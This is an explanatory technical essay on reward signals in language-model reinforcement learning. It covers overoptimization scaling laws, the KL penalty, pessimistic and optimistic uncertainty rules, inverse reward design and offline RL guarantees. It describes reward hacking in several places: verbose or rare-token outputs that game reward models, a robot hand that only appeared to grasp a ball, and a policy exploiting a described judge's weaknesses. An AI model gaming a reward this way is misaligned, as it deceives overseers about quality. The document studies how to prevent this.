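# Should policy optimizers be told how uncertain the reward is and where it came from?

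## Reward signals, optimizers and what could pass between them

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something outside the model scores them, and a procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Language model developers use this method late in training to turn a model that has learned to continue text into an assistant or an agent. In most of this work, the score is one number per output, with no margin of error and no record of what produced it, even though developers often know something about both. Researchers in several fields have asked whether passing that knowledge on would improve the result, and the answer depends a good deal on what receives it.

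### The training loop

Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on training language models, puts the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish" to two models and asks which poem is better. Nobody can write a program that settles the question. So developers collect human choices between such pairs, often many thousands of them, and fit a reward model to the choices: a language model whose final layer puts out a single number instead of a next word. The usual fitting rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

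$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If one poem scores one point higher than another, an annotator has a 73% chance of picking it. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities.

The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Here it maps a prompt to a probability for every possible poem. Suppose the policy writes four goldfish poems and the reward model scores them 1.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The training algorithm, meaning the procedure that changes the policy's parameters, now takes over. A common one, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each score with the group's average. In its simplest form it subtracts that average, 0.8, which leaves +1.0, +0.1, −0.4 and −0.7. Each of these then multiplies a gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make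 that poem more probable:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

In this formula θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, x for the prompt, y_i for a poem and A_i for its score relative to the average. The update makes the first poem more likely and the last two less likely. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), gets its baseline from a second trained network and limits the size of each step, but it also uses the score to scale each update, which requires a single number. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, finds that scalar scores are the most common format because they are simple and fit reinforcement learning.

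The reward model's score is a proxy reward, an imperfect measure that training optimizes in place of what people want. A gold reward is a stronger evaluation that stands in for true quality. Researchers keep it out of training so they can check how well gains in the proxy reward reflect gains in quality.

### The KL penalty

A reward model has seen only some kinds of answer, and a policy that moves far from where it started may produce others. The traditional safeguard is to charge the policy for moving. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives the standard form, in which the training algorithm maximizes

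$$r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The reference model, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, in units called nats. In practice the algorithm estimates it for each answer separately. If the policy now gives a poem twenty times the probability that the reference model gave it, the log ratio is about 3, and at β = 0.05 the penalty lowers the poem's score by 0.15 points.

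The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.05, a one-point lead in reward therefore multiplies an answer's relative odds by e²⁰, about 485 million. Real training stops long before it reaches that optimum, but under the formula a point that comes from the reward model's mistake raises an answer's odds as much as a point that comes from a better poem.

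The KL penalty has recently become less common. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and that the recipes for Moonshot's Kimi K2 through K3 include neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. One reason is that much current training uses verifiable rewards, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer, and Lambert considers these much less prone to the problem the penalty was meant to contain. Long tool-using tasks have also introduced a different kind of instability, which developers now address with other constraints on the update.

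### Overoptimization and the gold-reward method

The problem is overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy does improve at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy was the wrong target. The policy may produce long, confident answers that help nobody, or strings of rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's score. Both are examples of reward hacking, which means earning proxy reward in ways the designer would not endorse.

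Measuring the effect with people is expensive, because someone has to judge fresh outputs at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They scored the results with the gold model but never used those scores to train the policy.

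They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which changes no parameters: the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Either way, the gold score first climbed with the proxy score, then flattened, and then dropped while the proxy score kept going. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and with fitted constants α and β (this β is unrelated to the penalty's), the gold score followed

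$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The α term describes the initial gain and the β term the decay. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance optimization can go before it starts to do harm. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

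Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Contrary to expectation, the gold score of the larger, 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of the smaller one.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. Lambert takes the more favourable view that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues also explained why KL is a crude measure. A policy can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour drastically while adding little KL. The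 penalty per nat is the same whether or not the reward model is reliable in that region.

These experiments are four years old and the models in them were small, but the pattern has held up. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump in methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-reward method with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how the attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and no policy can gain more than

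$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, the data carry no information about any others, and the best of N random draws from a normal distribution grows only like the square root of log N. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by a little under 40%.

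As Aouad and colleagues raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew in line with the square root of log M, as predicted. The fit explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise, though for the smallest proxy, log M without the root fitted about as well. The experiments covered best-of-n and an idealized reweighting of sampled answers, but not an actual reinforcement learning run. The practical rule that follows is to let the KL budget grow with log M. A training algorithm that receives a reward of 1.8 for a poem cannot apply this rule unless someone also supplies M, because the score does not indicate whether 600 or 300,000 comparisons are behind it.

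### What a score can leave out

A reward score can be uncertain for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose the policy writes a goldfish poem as a palindrome, and no annotator ever judged a palindrome. The reward model's score is then an extrapolation. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove, and here a few hundred judgments of palindromes would be enough. Label noise occurs when, for example, a hurried annotator clicks on the wrong poem and would reverse the choice on a second look. Extra labels average out such mistakes, so noise makes learning slower and more expensive, but each new label is as error-prone as the last. Readers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, as when one loves rhyme and another finds it childish. More data then gives a more exact estimate of how readers divide, but a single score per poem cannot express that division.

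Disagreement in real preference data has several sources, including carelessness and differences in taste. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, cite agreement rates of 60 to 75% among human annotators and imitate the disagreement by flipping a quarter of their labels at random. Random flips are a reasonable way to imitate carelessness but a poor way to imitate taste, because people who dislike rhyme, for example, dislike it consistently.

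The distinction matters for overoptimization because noise alone does not seem to explain the fall. The gold labels in the 2022 experiments contained no noise at all, and the gold score fell anyway. Gao and colleagues also give an argument from statistics. Let the proxy score be the gold score X plus an independent error Z, with both normally distributed. Then of every extra point of proxy reward, a fraction

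$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

is real on average. If error and quality vary equally, half of each point is real. That is a disappointing rate of return, but it never turns negative, so under these assumptions the gold reward would go on rising. For the decline they mostly blame the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data. Longer answers might be better throughout that data, for instance, and the proxy would go on rewarding length far past the point where length helps. This is epistemic uncertainty in its most damaging form, since the policy's own progress carries it towards the answers the reward model understands least. Under some simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that collecting fresh labels in several rounds during training would shrink the β term's damage and leave the steady loss to noise where it was.

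Even a perfect copy of the gold reward would leave a gap between the reward and what people want. Gao and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The annotators judged what they saw and the labels matched their judgments, so no uncertainty estimate fitted to such labels would flag the problem.

A score also arrives without its provenance, meaning which annotator, rubric, program or model produced it and under what conditions. Wu lists human annotators, trained models acting as judges, fixed rules, knowledge bases and tools such as compilers among the sources in current use. On a coding task, an answer might score 1 because the code passed a set of tests or because a language model read the code and approved of it. If verifiable rewards are harder to overoptimize, the score from the tests deserves more trust, but a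 plain reward channel delivers both as the same number.

Feature attribution divides a score among the parts of the output that produced it. An attribution for the best goldfish poem might assign 1.5 of its 1.8 points to the end rhymes and 0.3 to everything else, and a developer who saw that would worry that the policy might learn only to rhyme. Wu describes two existing methods that come close to this. In one, annotators judge separate segments of an answer for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. In the other, heatmaps accompany the scores of generated images.

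### Four interfaces and two recipients

The reward interface is everything that passes from the source of the reward to the training algorithm or to the policy. For the goldfish poem it could take any of these forms:

1. A plain scalar. The training algorithm receives 1.8.
2. A scalar with a discount for uncertainty already folded in. Several reward models score the poem, a step in between subtracts something for their disagreement, and the training algorithm receives 1.2.
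3. A distribution or a vector. The training algorithm receives all the separate scores, or an average with a margin of error, or one score per criterion along with its source, and its update rule makes use of the difference.
4. A description in the policy's input. Before it writes, the policy reads a sentence such as "A model fitted to crowdworkers' choices will judge this poem, and it is unreliable on unusual verse forms."

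Wu counts written criticism as a reward format of its own. A developer can convert a critique into a number for the training algorithm, or show the text to the policy and ask for a revision.

When a reward is discounted for uncertainty, the training algorithm still receives only a single number. Coste and colleagues, for example, subtract a multiple of the variance among several reward models from their average score. Suppose that every model gives one poem 1.0, while another poem averages 1.6 and loses 0.6 for disagreement. The algorithm receives 1.0 for both poems and makes the same size of update for each. The discount may well be an improvement, but the algorithm receives no information about which poem was doubtful, so it cannot send that poem to a human annotator or lower the discount later when better data come in.

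The policy receives even less information. Its input is the prompt and the text it has written so far, with no reward, discounted or not. The optimizer uses the score to change the policy's parameters after the poem is finished. Over thousands of updates, a penalized reward can make a policy avoid the sort of poem that reward models disagree about. But when the policy starts its next poem, nothing in its input indicates how reliable the score will be.

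There are two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. For the training algorithm, the question is whether an update rule given the reward's uncertainty or provenance reaches a higher gold reward than one given only a score, when both use the same preference data. The comparison has to include a well-chosen stopping point, because early stopping reproduced much of the KL penalty's effect in 2022. An update rule has no behaviour of its own to adapt, so it will not exploit the extra information, though that information can be wrong or useless to it.

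A policy might use a description of the reward to write what people want when the evaluator is weak, or to write whatever that evaluator is likely to score highly. A warning in the prompt that the judge overrates rhyme, for example, would help equally with either.

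## When knowing the reward's uncertainty changes the best policy

### The case for sending only the mean

A simple argument suggests that the training algorithm doesn't need to know how uncertain the reward is or where it came from. Suppose five reward models have scored two answers. Answer A gets 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, while answer B gets 3 from every model. One of the models is right, each is equally likely to be, and nobody will ever find out which. A then earns 4 on average and B earns 3, so an optimizer that maximizes only the average should prefer A. The models' disagreement over A affects this choice only through A's average.

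The same holds for any policy and any number of answers, because expected reward is linear in the reward. Write r̄ for the average of everything the reward might be. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \bar r(x,y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL penalty comes through unchanged because it does not involve the reward.

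Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this result for tasks with many steps, in which the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value from every state. They inferred a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions. For a fixed policy, the value of a starting state is the sum of the rewards of all states, each weighted by how often the policy is expected to visit that state, with later visits discounted. These weights do not depend on the rewards, so averaging over the possible reward functions just replaces each reward with its mean. They also claim that this policy minimizes the expected loss under any of the usual norms for combining losses across starting states. Their proof supports this for a plain sum, which is all the argument here needs, but not for, say, the root of the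 summed squares, which is not linear.

The mean here is the posterior mean, the average after taking all the data into account, and calculating it already uses the uncertainty. Suppose the true quality of poems varies around 0 with variance 1, and each annotator's score adds noise with variance 1, all normally distributed. The posterior mean after N scores is their average multiplied by N/(N+1). A poem with a single score of 2 then has a posterior mean of 1.0, and one with a hundred scores averaging 1.5 has a posterior mean of 1.49. Ranking by posterior mean instead of raw average therefore puts the second poem ahead of the first. The multiplier is the fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) from Gao and colleagues' argument about noise, but here the noise differs between outputs, so the correction can change their order.

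Whoever supplies the reward can do this calculation first and send only the result. A risk-neutral training algorithm that will learn nothing more about the reward doesn't also need a measure of the uncertainty.

### When the mean is not enough

That conclusion holds only if, among other conditions, the developer is risk neutral. If a score of 0 stands for medical advice that injures someone, a developer may accept a lower average score to avoid it, and then the objective is no longer linear in the reward.

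Another condition is that no further information about the reward is available. Suppose someone can find out which of the five models is right before the policy answers. The policy can then write A in the four cases where A is worth 5 and B in the remaining case, for an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6. That is 0.6 more than it would average by always writing A, so it is worth giving up as much as 0.6 points to find out. If all five models had scored A at 4, the mean would have been the same but the information would have been worthless. A training algorithm can gather information by choosing which outputs to send to annotators. A policy might instead ask the user a clarifying question, but then the policy itself has to be given the uncertainty, and some researchers have trained policies that take beliefs about the reward as an input.

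The reward may also change later, when better labels come in. A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns only from outputs it samples. When β is small and A's reward is one point higher than B's, the optimal policy almost never samples B. If new labels then show that A's reward should be 0, a policy near that optimum has practically no chance of sampling B and learning that it is better. Keeping some probability on B slightly lowers average reward now but lets the policy adapt if the reward changes.

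### A pessimistic reward

Pessimism means valuing an uncertain output below its average estimated reward. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) later showed in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that one formula covers all three.

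Let p be the distribution of rewards that an output might deserve, such as A's five scores with a probability of one fifth each. Now imagine an opponent who can replace p with any other distribution Q in order to make the expected reward low, but who must pay β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is what the output is worth after the opponent's best move:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}$$

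To solve this, let C stand for the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and define Q\*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β)/C, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting the definition into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) = \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log C$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the opponent's best choice is Q\*, and what remains is

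$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For answer A at β = 1, the opponent raises the probability of the single 0 from 20% to 97%, and the effective reward is 1.58. At β = 10, shifting probability is penalized more heavily, so the probability of the 0 rises only to 29% and the effective reward is 3.78. Answer B's reward is always 3, so the opponent can't lower it. A therefore has a higher effective reward than B only when β is above about 2.6.

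As β grows without limit, the opponent can no longer afford to move at all, and the effective reward becomes the mean. As β shrinks to zero, moving costs nothing, all the probability goes to the lowest score, and the effective reward becomes the worst case. In between, expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

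where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, everything after the second term is zero. What is left is the variance penalty, with the multiple set to 1/(2β).

| Rule | Formula | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the scores | 4 | 3 |
| Worst case | lowest score | 0 | 3 |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | mean − variance/(2β) | 1.5 | 3 |
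| Variance penalty, β = 10 | mean − variance/(2β) | 3.75 | 3 |
| Effective reward, β = 1 | −β log E[exp(−r/β)] | 1.58 | 3 |
| Effective reward, β = 10 | −β log E[exp(−r/β)] | 3.78 | 3 |

(The variance of A's scores here is 5, from the usual formula for a sample.)

Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. Five scores give the variance only to within about 71%, and the later terms are even harder to estimate. They also set the opponent's β equal to the KL penalty's β, so the size of the discount needs no separate tuning. They say this is for simplicity, but the derivation doesn't require the two to match.

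This default can be badly wrong when scores are lopsided. At β = 0.05, the variance penalty puts answer A at −46, although no model scored it below 0. The exact formula gives 0.08. Hahami and colleagues point out that the approximation can fall below the lowest score when β is small. The KL coefficient is often small, so tying the penalty to it is a strange default. They report no training experiments, though other groups have tested such penalties on language models. Every version also depends on p. If the reward models share a mistake, their scores agree and no discount is applied.

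### Why a Bayesian derivation rewards uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with both signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)], which gives answers a bonus for disagreement. Answer A, whose mean is 4, gets a value of 4.78 when β = 1 and 4.18 when β = 10.

The formula comes from a method called control as inference, which treats "this answer is optimal" as an event. Given a reward r, the event has a probability proportional to exp(r/β). If we average that probability over the possible rewards and use the reference model as the prior, Bayes' rule gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times E[exp(r/β)]. The exponential curve bends upwards, so a chance of a high reward adds more than an equal chance of a low reward takes away. At β = 1, a score of 5 contributes e⁵, or about 148, and a score of 0 contributes 1. A's one terrible score therefore hardly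 affects its average, which is about 119, compared with about 20 for B.

The bonus comes from averaging an exponential of the reward, as control as inference does, and not from Bayesian reasoning itself. The posterior-mean argument is also Bayesian and gives no bonus. Averaging the exponential favours risk even when the reward function is known, while the pessimistic formula averages exp(−r/β) and penalizes risk. Economists call the two results certainty equivalents, meaning the sure payment that a risk-loving or a risk-averse person would value as much as the gamble. The choice of sign depends on the system's goals, so no amount of reward data can settle it. A bonus makes sense for a system that will get feedback on what it tries, but a penalty makes more sense when the concern is that the policy will exploit the reward model's errors.

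### The stated reward as evidence

The formulas above take the distribution p as given, but designers often write down one reward function with no estimate of its uncertainty. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed inferring the uncertainty from the reward's provenance, specifically the environment the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Alice tests it on maps that contain only grass, dirt and targets. After deployment, the robot comes across lava. The reward function assigns lava some value, but Alice never saw any behaviour that depended on that value, so it is not evidence of what Alice wants. The value for grass is evidence, because testing would have exposed a bad choice.

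To formalize this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to choose reward functions that work well in the training environment. Let φ(ξ) list the features of a trajectory ξ, such as the number of steps on grass, and let a vector of weights w turn those features into a reward. With w\* for the intended weights, w̃ for the stated ones and M̃ for the training environment,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(k\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\tilde w, \tilde M)\,]\big)$$

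where k expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a distribution over the intended weights. All values for lava fit the evidence equally well, because they all lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava. An exact calculation would have to work out the robot's behaviour under every reward function that Alice might have written, so the researchers approximated it. One of their approximations treats the stated reward as if Alice had demonstrated the behaviour it produces.

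A robot can know that lava's value is uncertain and still drive into it. If the prior for that value is symmetric around zero, so is the posterior, and a robot that plans with the mean will treat lava as neutral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in their appendix that planning for expected reward ignores all the uncertainty they inferred. Their robot therefore draws a set of plausible weights and looks for the trajectory whose worst-case reward under those weights is highest. Provenance could still help a risk-neutral robot if the prior were skewed towards unfamiliar terrain being harmful. The mean for lava would then be negative, but the robot could apply that prior only if it knew which terrain was unfamiliar to Alice.

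The researchers tested the method on small grid maps that were 5% lava. Their robot entered the lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. This held even when Alice forgot that lava might exist and the robot had no lava detector, only a list of 50 raw measurements for each square. The method did less well when Alice's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. Another test was a simple model of reward hacking, in which two sensors had always agreed in training but gave conflicting readings on lava. The literal robot went wherever the first sensor reported a target, while the researchers' robot headed for the target on which both sensors agreed.

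The worst case across several plausible reward functions depends on where each function's zero point is, and that point is arbitrary because adding a constant to a reward function changes none of the decisions it leads to. If every function rates one action at zero, the robot will choose another action only when all the functions prefer it. The same problem affects language models, because reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry rule also have arbitrary zero points. A reward model whose scores all sit ten points higher than the others' will hardly ever give the lowest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by measuring each function against the average features from the training environment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later development of the method, also lists comparison with a baseline among the ways to compute a cautious policy.

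Another way to set the zero is to measure regret, the shortfall from the best available answer under the same reward function. This can change the decision. Suppose A's lowest score were 2 instead of 0. An optimizer that maximizes worst-case reward would still choose B, whose lowest score is 3. But A would score at most 1 point below the better answer, while B could score 2 points below it, so an optimizer that minimizes worst-case regret would choose A. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, also notes that the two kinds of pessimism can lead to different policies. To calculate regret, an optimizer needs to know which model gave which score to each answer, and separate summaries of A and B do not include that.

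Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expected the distribution over rewards to be most valuable for asking the designer follow-up questions, which is again the information-gathering case.

### A guarantee for learning from fixed data

The best-known theoretical result in favour of pessimism does not depend on a developer's attitude to risk. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) starts from a problem that arises even with a single decision. Suppose one good action has a true value of 1 and the dataset contains 1,000 tries of it. Another hundred actions are worth 0, and the dataset contains one try of each. If every try adds noise with a standard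 deviation of 1, the highest reward recorded among the hundred will be about 2.5 on average, and the chance that all hundred rewards are below 1 is about one in thirty million. A learner who picks the action with the highest average will almost certainly pick a worthless one, because even though each estimate is unbiased, the highest is likely to be one that noise has inflated.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty Γ(a) from each estimate μ̂(a). Jin and colleagues require Γ to be an uncertainty quantifier, which means that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its penalty. In this example, 3.5 divided by the square root of the number of tries works with a probability of about 95%. The lucky action drops from 2.5 to −1, the good one only from 1 to 0.89, and the learner chooses correctly. In general, let â be the action with the highest penalized estimate and a\* the action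 that is truly best. Then

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\Gamma(a^*)$$

The outer steps hold because no estimate is off by more than its penalty, and the middle step holds because â had the highest penalized estimate. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action, here 0.22, however many badly measured alternatives there are. For a task with H steps, Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding bound

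$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\big]$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the optimal policy π\* would visit.

The bound is useful only if the penalties along that path are small. This is the coverage condition, and it requires the data to include enough of what the optimal policy does, but not enough of everything else. Jin and colleagues prove that, for a class of problems with linear structure, the loss under this condition shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded trajectories, and that no method can do much better. If the best goldfish poem is a palindrome and the data contain no palindromes, the condition fails, and a pessimistic learner will produce a decent poem of a familiar kind. The theorem also assumes that the recorded rewards come from the true reward function plus noise,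 so it offers no protection when the annotators were fooled.

This is consistent with the posterior-mean argument, in which a plain average was enough, because that argument relies on a prior. A Bayesian learner who expects the values of actions to vary around 0 with a variance of 0.1 would multiply an average from one try by 0.09 and an average from 1,000 tries by 0.99. The lucky action's average then falls from 2.5 to 0.23, and the good action wins with no explicit penalty. But if the learner assumes a variance of 1, the lucky action's average falls only by half, to 1.25, and the lucky action wins. The posterior mean is therefore the right summary only if the posterior is right, whereas the pessimistic guarantee needs no prior.

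Theorists disagree about how much of this holds with a KL penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that with the penalty, a learner can use its reward estimates as they are. It can get within ε of the optimum using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, as with the best pessimistic methods, and the data again need to cover only the optimal policy. This works because, for rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy changes no answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), so one lucky score cannot make a rarely seen answer dominate completely. However, the number of samples in the guarantee grows with that same factor, which is 485 million at β = 0.05. The guarantee does not apply to training without a KL penalty.

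Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that the problem returns when β falls below roughly H/log n, where H is the effective length of the task and n the number of samples. If the reference model generated the data and many actions appear only rarely, planning with the plain estimates can then lose a constant fraction of the achievable reward, even though the data cover the optimal policy well. Liu's pessimistic method does not fail in these cases. But Liu also cites an earlier result that weakens the general case for pessimism. For single decisions judged only by performance on the worst possible problem, adding a bonus for uncertainty, subtracting a penalty and doing neither are equally good, up to constant factors. Pessimism has an advantage in problems where the data happen to cover good behaviour. That seems true of fine-tuning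 a competent language model, but it is an assumption about the data.

### Answering doubt with variety

A cautious policy responds to doubt by avoiding the doubtful answer. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose that it should vary its answers instead. They replace the single reward function with a distribution ρ over reward functions, let the policy write n answers, and count only the best answer under each function:

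$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_n \sim \pi}\Big[\max_i R(x, y_i)\Big]$$

Suppose 80% of readers want only a rhyming goldfish poem and 20% want only free verse. The policy that maximizes the mean reward always rhymes. Now suppose the policy writes two drafts, each of which rhymes with probability q. It pleases the first group unless both drafts are free verse, and the second unless both rhyme. The new objective is then 0.8(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.2(1 − q²), which is highest at q = 0.8. With four drafts, the best share of rhyming poems falls to about 61%, because another rhyming draft adds little once there are a few. Unlike the usual way to maintain variety, a bonus for randomness, this objective doesn't reward poems that no reader wants.

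The objective assumes that someone will pick the best draft afterwards. With n = 1 it is the mean reward, and the best policy always rhymes. With two drafts and answers A and B, the objective leads the policy to write A 73% of the time. A user who sees both drafts and can tell which is better gets 4.16 points on average, compared with 4 if the policy always writes A. A user who sees only one draft gets 3.73 on average. So the method suits brainstorming, search with a reliable checker, and models that developers will fine-tune again, a use that GX-Chen and colleagues mention. It is less suited to a deployed assistant that gives one answer.

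GX-Chen and colleagues also compared their method with pessimistic rules on mathematics problems that each had eight judges, of whom six, three or one had the correct answer. Their method was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training, the minimum score, or the mean score minus the standard deviation. The minimum score was always zero because no answer could match both the correct and the wrong judges, so it gave the model nothing to learn from.

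### What one number per output can convey

If the developer has already fixed β, the source of the reward can calculate the effective reward before sending it. A training algorithm that receives 1.58 for A and 3 for B makes the same updates as one that receives all ten scores and does the calculation itself. Risk aversion of this kind is therefore no reason to send the algorithm more than one number per output. The same is true of the mean, the minimum, the variance penalty and any other rule that scores each output separately.

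Some rules cannot work that way. The objective of GX-Chen and colleagues credits each draft with the amount by which the best score in its group would fall without it, so the training algorithm needs every reward function's score for every draft. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, start from a penalty on the uncertainty of the policy as a whole:

$$\sqrt{(\pi - \pi_0)^\top \Sigma\, (\pi - \pi_0)}$$

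Here π₀ is the reference policy, and Σ contains the variance of each output's reward error and the covariances between those errors. Suppose a policy moves all its probability from an output of known value to two new outputs, half to each, and the reward error on each has a variance of 4. The variance of the policy's average reward error is 2 if the two errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and 4 if they are identical, so a discount set for each output separately can't be right in both cases.

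Banerjee and Gopalan assume independent errors and prove that a policy constrained in this way is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the reference. In their simulation with a thousand outputs, the variance of the reward error ranged from 3 to 100. Accounting for this variance cut the standard deviation of the policy's return from 0.13 to 0.04 and barely changed the average return. An optimizer gains little from knowing the uncertainty when it is about the same everywhere. When the variances all lay between 70 and 100, the standard deviation fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

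An algorithm given only the posterior mean of a reward also cannot work out how much to change it when new ratings arrive. For example, the two poems have posterior means of 1.0 and 1.49, the first based on one annotator and the second on a hundred. If one more annotator gives each poem a 0, the first mean should drop to 0.67 and the second only to 1.47.

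## Economic models of hiding a performance measure from the agent

### When information cannot hurt

In the cases so far, extra information about the reward was at worst useless. That is true of any decision-maker who chooses well and shares the designer's goal, because such a decision-maker can ignore whatever doesn't help. Let θ be an unknown fact, such as which judge will read a poem, let s be a signal about it, and let u(a, θ) be the payoff from action a. Then

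$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta) \mid s]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

because on the left the action can vary with the signal, while on the right it has to be the same every time.

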